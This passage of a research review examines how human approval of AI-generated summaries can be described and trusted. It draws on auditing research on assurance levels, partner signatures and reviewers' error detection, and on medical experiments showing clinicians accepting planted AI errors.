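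Weekly samples are better at catching a sudden decline in accuracy than at measuring a rare error. With a hypothetical sample of 20 and an error rate of 0.6 per cent, the sample would contain no errors in nearly nine weeks out of ten. If an update raised the rate to 5 per cent, the sample would contain at least one error in about two weeks out of three. An organisation that produces many similar AI summaries could copy the whole arrangement, provided it resumed checking every summary whenever it changed the model or the type of document.

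### Auditors' own use of AI

Accountants face the same problem inside their own firms, where AI tools now read contracts and pick out unusual transactions. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, issued guidance in June 2025 that combines a worked example of an AI tool with advice on documentation. In a review published alongside it, the regulator found that the six largest firms had procedures for approving automated tools before use but were not formally monitoring how the tools affected audit quality.

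In the United States, PCAOB staff reported in July 2024 on conversations with audit firms about generative AI. The firms generally said that they held the employee who used a tool responsible for the result, and that they expected supervisors to review the work as closely as they would without AI. The report did not create a new rule. Neither document lowers the level of assurance when a machine does some of the reading. Auditors must still gather enough evidence to give reasonable assurance in their opinions.

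### How the definitions compare

The nearest audit levels in the last column are approximate, because only the auditors' own rules and schemes were written to fit ISAE 3000.

| Rule or scheme | What is checked | How deeply | By whom | What is recorded | Nearest audit level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines on Article 50(4) | Published AI text on matters of public interest | Substance, with fact-checking as a minimum | Someone with relevant knowledge, who may be an insider | Public contact details for whoever is responsible | Limited assurance at best, without independence or a report |
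| Code of Practice, Commitment 4 | The same text | As the signatory's policy provides | The signatory's own reviewers | The policy, staffing and responsible person, but not each review | None; evidence that a control exists |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Output of high-risk systems | Enough for effective oversight; two separate checks for some biometric matches | People whom the deployer assigns | No record of each check under Article 14 itself | None; requirements for designing a control |
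| Meaningful involvement | An automated decision about a person | All relevant data | Someone with authority and competence to change the decision | Whatever the organisation needs to show real involvement | None; a test of the reviewer's power |
| E0 to E4 | Any text or part of one | From no review to validation in several stages | Software, the author or others | A code, with no list of checks | From no assurance at E0 to possibly reasonable assurance at E4 |
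| H, HA and AH | Reports on mathematical proofs | Not covered by the labels; scope notes give it | A human reviewer, with or without AI | Authorship, if the archive shows it | None for the labels; limited assurance for the overall finding |
| AAL-1 to AAL-4 | AI companies and their systems | From a few weeks of tests to continuous verification | Outside auditors | An audit report stating scope and level | Limited assurance or less at AAL-1, rising above it |
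| Staged review (hypothetical example) | AI prescriptions for acne | Every case at first, then a weekly sample | A physician | Approvals at first, then later reviews | Full checking, then tests of a control |
| Regulators' guidance on AI in audits | Audit work that uses AI | As deeply as the audit requires | The audit team and its supervisors | The audit file | Reasonable assurance, for an audit |

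The table's columns on people and on depth are largely separate. Data protection law sets strict requirements for the reviewer's authority but is vague about the amount of checking, while Xexéo's scale does the opposite. An approver could easily combine the two by stating who reviewed which version, whether they could have rejected it, what they compared it with, and how much of it they covered. The approver would still need to address omissions separately, because no definition in the table outside the auditors' rules expressly requires a reviewer to start from the sources and look for what the text left out.

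## Experiments on how readers understand assurance levels and signatures

Readers can misunderstand a review even when the approver describes it precisely. Graded sign-off is useful only if readers of an AI summary notice which level of checking it received and adjust their trust to match. Accounting researchers have studied for decades whether readers of auditors' reports do this. In a typical experiment, participants all see the same company information but read differently worded accountant's reports, then rate how confident they feel.

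### Do readers notice the lower level?

Readers can usually tell different levels of assurance apart, at least when the report spells out the difference. *An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance* (Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett, 2003) tested 792 shareholders on reports about environmental and sustainability information. It compared a traditional high assurance report with four formats for moderate assurance, an older term for roughly what accountants now call limited assurance. The shareholders generally thought the moderate reports offered less assurance than the high one.

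In *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, Low and Boo (2012) varied whether limited and reasonable assurance reports compared the work done, and the assurance it gave, with the other level. When neither report had this comparison, participants couldn't tell the two levels apart. When only the limited assurance report had it, as the rules then required, participants who knew more about assurance could tell them apart but the others couldn't. When both reports had it, both groups could.

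This suggests that even an approver who did a thorough check should mention the lesser check they could have done. The model statement for reasonable assurance given earlier doesn't make this comparison. A newcomer might understand it better with an extra sentence, such as "This was a fuller check than our limited review, which covers only some of the claims and documents."

Readers who notice that a report gives a lower level of assurance may still trust it too much. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for a mismatch between what readers expect from a report and what auditors think it provides. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) measured this gap between 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for amateur investors. Both groups read a fictional electronics company's account of its water use, with a report giving either limited or reasonable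 assurance. They rated their confidence from 1 to 11 on three questions.

| Average rating | Auditors, reasonable | Auditors, limited | Students, reasonable | Students, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly stated | 7.9 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Accurate | 7.6 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Complete | 7.2 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| All three | 7.5 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The two groups roughly agreed about reasonable assurance. The auditors' overall rating was 1.7 points lower for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance, while the students' was only 0.9 points lower. These differences are about 0.9 and 0.5 standard deviations within each group, so the students reacted in the right direction but about half as strongly. After reading a limited assurance report, the average student was still slightly confident, with a rating above the scale's midpoint of 6, but the average auditor was not.

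The students were more confident than the auditors mainly about accuracy and fairness. On completeness, their ratings were only about 0.2 points higher. Bhaskar and colleagues ran their main tests on the average of the three questions, so this breakdown is only suggestive. If the same pattern holds for AI summaries, readers may already be a little wary of omissions, which a limited check is likely to miss, but too ready to believe the claims a summary includes.

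Ordinary readers would probably do worse than these students, who had to answer questions about the level of assurance correctly before giving their ratings. Those who got them wrong received feedback and tried again. *Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types*, an experiment published in June 2026, shows how much difference this can make. The researchers gave 87 business students in Egypt an explanation of the levels, then a report on a fictional renewable energy company. When asked which level the report gave, 39 of them (45 per cent) got it wrong.

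The researchers excluded those 39 and found that the other 48 reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance. Among students who saw an audit firm's reports, for example, average reliance on the company's information rose from 6.3 to 7.5 on a ten-point scale. But every student saw limited assurance first and reasonable assurance second, so some may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers expected. The 45 per cent who were excluded are more relevant to AI summaries, because the readers of those summaries will include people who misunderstand an approval.

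Readers can even rank the levels in the wrong order. Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, tested 436 American amateur investors. When the sustainability assurance report was separate from the financial one, participants found the company's information more credible, and made higher investment judgements, with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance. When one report covered both, the level made no difference. The same four researchers had reported this reversal in a 2017 conference paper, *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, so it is safest to count the two papers as one result. They conclude that even slight changes in wording can make limited assurance look like the higher level.

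That result is an outlier, but an organisation would be unwise to assume that its staff will correctly guess which of two unfamiliar labels means the more thorough check. Staff would probably be less likely to mix up "partly checked" and "fully checked" than "limited" and "reasonable", since a "reasonable" check doesn't sound especially thorough in everyday English.

A change in confidence also may not change what people do. *Does level of CPA firm assurance affect investing decisions?* (Schneider, 2020) compared people who saw one of four levels of accountant assurance. Their risk ratings suggested that companies might find a higher level worth paying for, but the amounts they chose to invest did not. A committee could likewise rate a spot-checked summary as riskier and still make the same decision.

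### How readers take "nothing has come to our attention"

Most of the evidence suggests that readers treat the negative wording as weaker than a positive opinion. Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney (2020), in *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures*, separately varied the parts of an assurance report on greenhouse gas emissions. A positively worded conclusion and the label "reasonable assurance" each raised readers' confidence, and each added to the other's effect.

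An approver who has compared 47 claims with their sources might be tempted to write "I confirm that this summary is accurate" instead of "I found nothing wrong in the claims I checked", because readers would probably trust the summary more even though the work was identical. Accounting standards forbid practitioners to replace the second kind of statement with the first. An organisation that lets approvers write their own statements would need a similar rule.

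Readers may recognise that the negative form is weaker without knowing what it means. Schelluch and Gay (2006), in *Assurance provided by auditors' reports on prospective financial information*, asked auditors, preparers and users about reports on company forecasts. Participants could distinguish positively from negatively worded conclusions, but the shareholders' answers suggested that the negative wording might confuse them. The auditors also believed the forecasts were more reliable than the other groups did, the reverse of the usual expectation gap. Perhaps people were sceptical of forecasts whatever an auditor wrote about them, and some readers may feel the same way about AI summaries.

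Adding caveats to a positive statement is another option, but it is unclear how much the choice of format matters. Hasan and colleagues tested four formats for moderate assurance and found only one significant difference, which was that an opinion on the procedures conveyed more assurance than a positive conclusion with a paragraph on its limitations. The negative format didn't differ significantly from any of the other three.

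### Does it help to describe the work?

Accounting standards rely on a description of the procedures to show readers how much assurance a limited assurance conclusion provides. The experiments give little support to this idea. In *Understanding assurance services reports*, Roebuck, Simnett and Ho (2000) gave shareholders reports describing either more or less work, and the difference had no detectable effect on how much assurance they perceived. The shareholders did perceive more assurance in reports on past information than in reports on forecasts, so they weren't ignoring the reports altogether.

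Twenty years later, Vera-Muñoz and colleagues tested a more explicit description. Some versions of their emissions report included a procedure considered essential for reasonable assurance, and others stated that the practitioner had not performed it. Neither version significantly changed readers' confidence.

These results are a problem for the model sign-off statements, which depend on sentences like "I also read 15 of the 60 documents". But simple fractions might work better than technical descriptions, because anyone can see that 15 is a quarter of 60, while most people don't know which procedures matter when someone checks an emissions figure. Nobody seems to have tested this on approvals of AI text.

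It is probably safest to put the comparison before the details: "This was a partial check. A full check would have covered all 120 claims and all 60 documents." The details are still worth recording for the minority of readers who will use them and anyone who later has to establish what the approver did. Quick, in a review of research on the expectation gap, notes that auditors can also narrow the gap by doing more than their duties require. For AI summaries, that would mean using "approved" on its own only for those that have had the full check most readers will assume.

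### What a personal signature changes

Many countries require the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report in their own name as well as the firm's. In theory, partners who sign personally will take more care over the audit. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found some support for this in the United Kingdom. They compared companies before and after the country introduced the requirement, then compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

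In the first year with signatures, abnormal accruals fell. These are the parts of reported profit that rest on accounting estimates and that the company's circumstances don't explain, and researchers treat them as a possible sign that managers manipulated the results. Fewer companies met an earnings threshold, auditors qualified more reports, and profits became more informative. Audit fees also rose. Carcello and Li suggest, in a passage reproduced in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, that a more accountable partner may have the audit team do more work, which would fit the higher fees. Readers may also have benefited. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) found that analysts of British companies had better information after the change, partly because audits had improved.

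The United States chose a weaker rule. Since 31 January 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner on a form on the PCAOB's website, due within 35 days after the audit report first appears in a regulatory filing. The partner still signs only the firm's name on the report itself. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) examined the first few months of this rule. Chan Li co-wrote both studies.

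Several measures of audit quality improved from the previous year when the American rule took effect. To test whether the rule caused the improvement, the researchers compared the affected companies with two groups that the rule didn't affect. Companies in one group had already been naming the partner at their annual meetings, and those in the other had auditors who signed just before the rule began. If quality improved by the same amount in all three groups, the improvement can't be attributed to the rule.

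Compared with these groups, eight of nine measures of quality showed no significant effect, and their confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than a third of a standard deviation. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their profits somewhat sooner. Fees rose about 4 per cent relative to the companies that had named partners early, but not significantly relative to the other group.

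Several things could explain why the British and American results differ. A British partner signs the report itself, while an American partner's name goes on a separate form that few readers will open. Steven Harris, a PCAOB board member who wanted signatures, called the form a compromise. American partners also faced more lawsuits and closer inspection to begin with, so a name on a form may have added little pressure. The research methods could explain part of the difference too. The British rule applied to financial years starting from April 2008, so its first year coincided with the financial crisis, which may have affected British companies differently from the foreign companies in Carcello and Li's comparison.

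Evidence from the Netherlands makes it harder to attribute the difference to the signature alone. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) studied a Dutch rule that, like Britain's, required partners to sign. They used British companies as a comparison because the two countries introduced signatures at different times. They found no substantial change in audit quality, and their tests suggested that any effect was too small to matter economically. Together, the studies suggest that requiring auditors to sign personally improves their work slightly at best.

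The evidence from psychology is weaker than it once seemed. In 2012 Shu and others reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the end. In 2020 the original researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not replicate the effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after outside researchers showed that someone had almost certainly fabricated the data in its field experiment. The paper compared two places to sign, so its retraction does not settle whether signing makes people more careful than not signing.

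A named sign-off could still matter more for AI summaries than for audits. Firms, regulators and clients were already watching audit partners before audit rules required their signatures, whereas someone who clicks "approve" anonymously may have nobody watching. With a name, readers would at least know whom to ask about the check.

### Labels on AI text

Hardly any experiments from 2025 or 2026 test how readers respond to a label such as "AI-generated, human-reviewed". Most compare text labelled AI-written with text labelled human-written. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed using AI lost some of their audience's trust. In a study by Zhu and others, readers rated identical texts far more highly when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI".

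Akpinar and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 69 readers with relevant expertise rated summaries of machine learning papers. Each paper had three summaries: one written by its authors, one written by a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one written by the authors and edited by the model. Readers couldn't reliably tell which was which. They gave the edited summaries the best ratings, including for trustworthiness, and the fully AI-written ones the worst.

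Readers evidently accept some AI involvement, but in this experiment a person wrote the text and the model polished it, which is the reverse of a person approving an AI summary. The edited versions also earned more trust although nobody had checked them against the papers, which suggests that readers trust well-written text more whether or not anyone has verified it. A "human-reviewed" label might restore some of the trust that an "AI-generated" label removes, but if the reviewer only skimmed the text, the label would leave readers worse off.

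The audit experiments are also an imperfect guide to readers of AI summaries. Their participants generally read one or two reports about an invented company and knew that an accountant or another outside specialist had done the checking. Someone at work may see dozens of approvals a week, many from colleagues, and soon stop noticing the wording. The experiments also measured participants' confidence in the information without a correct answer to compare it with, so they can show that students trusted limited assurance more than auditors did, but not which group was more accurate.

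A reader of an AI summary can often open the source documents. Researchers could give employees a summary that omits something important, attach one of the four model statements at random, and record how many employees open the documents before making a decision. If no more did so after reading "I did not look for omissions" than after reading "approved", the extra wording would have little value for those readers.

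## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

How much checking an AI summary needs depends partly on how often approvers read an error without recognising it. Researchers measure this by planting errors in a document, giving it to reviewers and counting how many they catch. Accounting researchers were doing this with auditors by 1994, and medical researchers now do something similar with doctors who use AI.

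### What auditors catch in each other's work

Auditors record their tests and conclusions in working papers, which more senior colleagues review before the firm signs its report. Audit managers spend more than half their time on these reviews, according to Bamber and Ramsay in *Workpaper Reviews*.

Reviewers still miss many errors. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, surveyed earlier experiments and concluded that reviewers rarely caught more than 50 per cent of the planted errors, even in highly simplified settings. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, ran a somewhat more realistic experiment and also found overall rates below 50 per cent, but reviewers who specialised in the client's industry caught 75 per cent of the errors common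 in that industry. Subject knowledge therefore seems to matter a good deal, which is a reason to have a pharmacist approve an AI-derived summary about drug doses.

Reviewers' rank also affects which errors they catch. In 1994, Ramsay compared audit managers with seniors, who rank below them. The seniors were better at finding mechanical errors, such as wrong sums and miscopied figures, while the managers were better at finding conceptual errors, such as a misapplied or misread test. In 1999, Harding and Trotman found the same pattern one rank lower, with junior staff doing better than seniors on mechanical errors but worse on conceptual ones. A junior paired with a senior outperformed two people of the same rank.

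Bamber and Ramsay found that auditors' reviews were slower and less accurate when each reviewer looked for only one type of error than when everyone looked for everything. Their experiment, with 35 managers and 39 seniors, tested a division of labour that professional guidance had recommended. An organisation might be tempted to divide the review of an AI summary in a similar way. A junior would check only for mechanical errors, such as a cost of $4.1 million that became $1.4 million, and a specialist would check only for conceptual ones, such as a conclusion that the documents don't support.

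*Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that reviewers were overconfident in their judgements about errors, and that seniors were no better calibrated than junior staff. An approver's confidence that they checked a summary properly is therefore weak evidence that they did.

Extra effort doesn't always help reviewers catch errors. Asare and McDaniel, in *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity* (1996), found that reviewers repeated more of the work when they didn't know the preparer, but caught no more of the errors in individual items. When the task was complex, reviewers who did know the preparer caught more wrong overall conclusions. Familiarity is a threat to independence under the ethics code, but here it seems to have helped reviewers know where to look.

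Reviewers may also fail to report errors they catch. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors at six firms in Germany what they would do if they found a probable material error after the formal review had ended. Auditors were more willing to report it in an office that treated mistakes as something to learn from than in one that looked for someone to blame. In the blaming office, they were also less willing to report a colleague's error than their own. Both effects appeared only for mechanical errors. Someone who spots a mistake in an AI summary that a colleague has already approved may well feel the same reluctance.

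Review also helps audit firms because auditors do better work when they expect somebody to check it. An organisation that has a person review an AI agent's work still gets the checking, but probably little of this added benefit.

### Wrong suggestions about medical images

In 2023 Dratsch and others asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists graded each scan on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Some of the suggested grades were deliberately wrong.

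Radiologists chose the right grade about 80 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that accuracy fell to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced ones and 45.5 per cent among the very experienced when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any. A wrong grade also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because the difference between neighbouring grades can be a small matter of judgement.

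Experience gave more protection in a 2025 experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. In 30 readings of the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 19 times without AI but only seven times with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers, it is hard to say whether experts generally resist this kind of error or whether these experts happened to.

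### An AI system that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial of whether reviewers notice when a reliable system becomes unreliable. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but its accuracy in the trial was 90 per cent for the first ten recordings, 60 per cent for the second ten, 50 per cent for the third and zero for the last.

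Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last, where guessing at random between the two possible answers would have given 50 per cent. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants had to override the AI to answer correctly.

Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, a technique called cognitive forcing, and could then change their answer. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, but their final answers got worse, so they were replacing correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. In the last block, their final accuracy was 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in the group that saw the AI's answer first.

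Only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even where their unaided accuracy hadn't dropped. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with a system they believed to be 96 per cent accurate doubted themselves first.

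The trial has limits. Participants heard isolated recordings and knew little else about the patient. The decline was much faster and deeper than most real ones would be. In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another clue that something had broken, so they can't fully separate the effects of this mismatch from those of the wrong advice. The mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, because participants faced the same mismatch when they gave their first answers, which were more accurate.

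In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten, so a participant who agreed with everything would have scored 90 per cent, but the average participant scored 81. Reviewers can make good output worse as well as fail to fix bad output, and an approver who can edit an AI summary could do the same.

### Errors in AI-drafted messages and advice

The experiment most similar to approving a summary comes from primary care, where many American doctors now receive AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and others, 20 doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. The doctors could edit each draft before sending it.

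Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third ignored urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

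The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty AI-generated drafts they reviewed. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90 per cent said they trusted the drafts and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use.

For each error, between seven and nine doctors sent the draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed the error, at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. Those doctors would have looked like careful reviewers in a log of edits.

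The blood clot and ketoacidosis errors are omissions, so a doctor could catch them only by tracing the warning signs from the patient's message to the draft. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the ketoacidosis case. The doctors were comparing one short message with one short reply, which is far easier than tracing findings from 60 documents into a summary.

The simulation was small and local, and the doctors weren't treating real patients. Because no group wrote replies without AI, it can't show whether the drafts made care worse or whether doctors working alone would also have missed the ketoacidosis.

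*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to sound advice, while for the other half the researchers had added errors to the advice on three of the cases. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

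Doctors who received sound advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those who received the faulty advice. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. These figures cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole difference arose in the other three, and the cases were equally hard, the doctors with faulty advice would have got about 62 per cent of those diagnoses right.

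Every group in the trial had AI and training, so the trial can't show whether the faulty advice made doctors perform worse than they would have on their own, or whether the training helped. It does show that doctors were still susceptible to faulty advice after 20 hours of training.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Material | Share of AI output or work with errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit experiments reviewed by Gold and colleagues | Auditors of various ranks | Working papers | Varied | Rarely more than 50% of errors caught |
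| Dratsch and others | 27 radiologists | Mammograms | Some of the suggestions | Right grade in 20% to 46% of cases with wrong advice |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 doctors and final-year students | 40 heart sounds | 10%, rising to 100% | 58% of wrong answers overridden in the last block |
| Biro and others | 20 primary care doctors | 18 draft messages | 22% | About a third of faulty drafts corrected |
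| ChatGPT-4o trial in Pakistan | 44 AI-trained doctors | Six written cases | 50% in one group | Leading diagnosis right in 76% of cases, against 91% with sound advice |

The results aren't directly comparable, because finding a mistake in a file is a different task from choosing between two labels. But in none of these experiments was a reviewer's approval proof that the errors were gone. Similar experiments on AI-written research summaries or legal drafts seem scarce.

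### Why reviewers miss errors

Schlicker and colleagues found that people who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better than those who saw the answer first. The usual explanation for missed errors is that a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first anchors on it and looks for reasons to agree. Something else must have been at work here, plausibly the authority that participants gave to the AI.

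Biro and others emphasise how rarely the 18 drafts were wrong. People tend to pay less attention as a system proves reliable. In the heart-sound trial, however, participants faced wrong answers more and more often, and most still didn't notice. Frequent errors may sharpen attention only if the reviewer finds out about them. The participants never learned whether their answers were right, and someone who approves AI summaries often won't either.

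*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify. This is a problem for summaries of many documents. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan within seconds, but an approver who doubts the sentence "none of the sites reported an injury" has to search every site's report.

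Reviewers may miss more errors in fluent text because they are less likely to reread a smooth sentence than a clumsy one. NEJM Clinician describes the Pakistani trial as a test of this "fluency trap", but the researchers did not vary how well the advice was written. To isolate the effect of fluency, they would have had to give some doctors the same errors in awkward prose. Akpinar and colleagues found that readers trusted AI-polished summaries more than the originals, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

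None of these trials compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones either. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gives some indirect evidence. Radiologists in that experiment spent an average of 13 seconds on each mammography exam with AI support, compared with 21 without it. With AI, they found 7 per cent fewer of the cancers but were better at clearing healthy women. They may have looked less carefully, or may have learned from the AI which scans to dismiss. AI doesn't always make radiologists faster. In an earlier study cited in the paper, they took 72 seconds with AI and 63 without it.

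Auditors have long worked under tight time budgets. In *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, Bernardi and Arnold gave 152 managers and 342 seniors a hypothetical audit and estimated that auditors might underreport their hours in more than two-thirds of situations requiring overtime. Underreported hours make a budget look adequate when it isn't. If approvers of AI summaries also underreport their hours, a manager reading their timesheets will conclude that an hour per summary is enough.

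### Do the usual remedies work?

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer is probably the most popular proposal. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Buçinca and others in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI. The heart-sound trial found no such benefit, and its result in the last block suggests the opposite effect.

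This doesn't rule out something similar for summaries. A participant who disagreed with the AI about a heart sound could only replay the recording, which left open who was right. An approver who lists a document's main findings before reading the summary can settle a disagreement by reopening the document. The list gives the approver something specific to look for, which may matter more than having formed an opinion.

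Recording a reviewer's opinion before they see the AI's output can show how they respond to AI, even when it doesn't prevent errors. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then again with AI. When they changed a grade, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. An organisation that recorded approvers' first and final judgements could see whether they were learning from the AI or just deferring to it.

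Liu and colleagues report that showing people the reasons for an AI system's answer doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. More reasoning from the model may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased output sharply reduced the benefit that doctors got from AI, and asking the model for step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

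Links from each claim to its source let the approver check the claim, rather than offering more argument for it. They make checking easier, so if people defer more when checking is hard, links should reduce deference. But none of these trials tested links, and an approver can't use them to find omissions.

Warnings seem to do little to stop reviewers from accepting a system's errors. In a chest X-ray experiment described in the imaging review, clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

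Compulsory checkpoints give people a chance to review but don't ensure that they do. Islam and colleagues built a system in which AI agents write literature reviews and a researcher has to approve each stage. They then surveyed 63 people who had tried it briefly, and 22 said they would trust the AI's summaries and reports without further human checking. This is discouraging, because they had just used a tool designed to make them check. However, the survey recorded what people said they would do, not how many errors they caught, so it can't give a detection rate.

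Giving reviewers practice at doing the work looks more promising. In *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality* (Carrasco, 2016), a dissertation experiment, accounting students who had prepared some audit tests themselves caught more planted mechanical errors when they later reviewed similar work. Students also did better when a senior auditor was in the room. An organisation could have its approvers occasionally write a summary themselves, which would also give them a better idea of what an AI agent is likely to leave out.

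Adding a second reviewer is the measure best supported by auditing research. Owhoso and colleagues combined the results of seniors and managers who had worked separately, and found that the seniors caught errors the managers had missed, mainly mechanical ones. If two doctors each independently missed two-thirds of the faulty messages, together they would still miss 44 per cent, and more if they shared blind spots. Two reviewers with different knowledge are therefore better than two with similar knowledge, provided that both review the whole text.

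Planted test errors could also serve as routine quality control. In a short commentary, *A human in the loop is not a control*, the consultant Neely (2026) argues that any executive who relies on human oversight should plant known errors in the review queue and measure how many the reviewers catch. This advice is sensible and resembles how auditors test a company's controls before relying on them. Nobody seems to have run a trial of whether planting errors makes reviewers better.

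The measurement would need a fair number of planted errors. If an approver catches 15 of 20, the best estimate of their detection rate is 75 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 51 to 91 per cent. The organisation would have to remove every planted error before anyone used the text. It would also have to hide the test, because approvers who know that this week's queue contains planted errors will read more carefully than usual.

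### When people do better with AI

Large trials of medical screening show clear benefits from AI. The best evidence is from a Swedish mammography trial called MASAI, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Among almost 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers per scan. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, and healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm.

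AI also helped in colonoscopy, where a system marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor works. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8 per cent of patients with the system and 40.4 per cent without it. In a second trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1 and 20.3 per cent. Neither these trials nor MASAI measured deaths.

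These results are compatible with the seeded-error experiments, because the screening trials measured the overall result while the seeded-error experiments measured only cases where the AI was wrong. For example, a doctor might be right 80 per cent of the time alone, 95 per cent with correct AI advice and 40 per cent with wrong advice. If the AI is right nine times out of ten, the doctor's accuracy with AI rises to 89.5 per cent (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40). The AI stops being helpful only when its own accuracy drops to about 73 per cent.

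Patients care about the overall result, but someone who relies on a sign-off wants to know about the bad tenth of cases, because the reviewer is there to catch them. The tasks also differ, since the screening systems mostly flagged something a doctor could then inspect, while an agent that writes a summary determines what the approver will see.

In open-ended work, doctors using AI have sometimes done worse than the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to GPT-4 for a set of written cases. According to Sánchez, the doctors with access scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. A later randomised trial of patient care tasks did find a modest improvement with GPT-4, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic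 Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

Some people conclude from such results that human review can do more harm than good. They argue that if an AI system is better than the reviewer, the reviewer's changes are mostly noise. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes this view and adds that doctors tend to reject correct advice that contradicts their first impression and accept wrong advice that agrees with it.

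The argument is strongest when reviewers have only their own judgement to rely on, and much weaker when an approver can open the source. If the source gives the failure rate as 7 per cent, that settles the question however clever the agent is. The argument does suggest that approvers should change a claim only after finding the passage that contradicts it.

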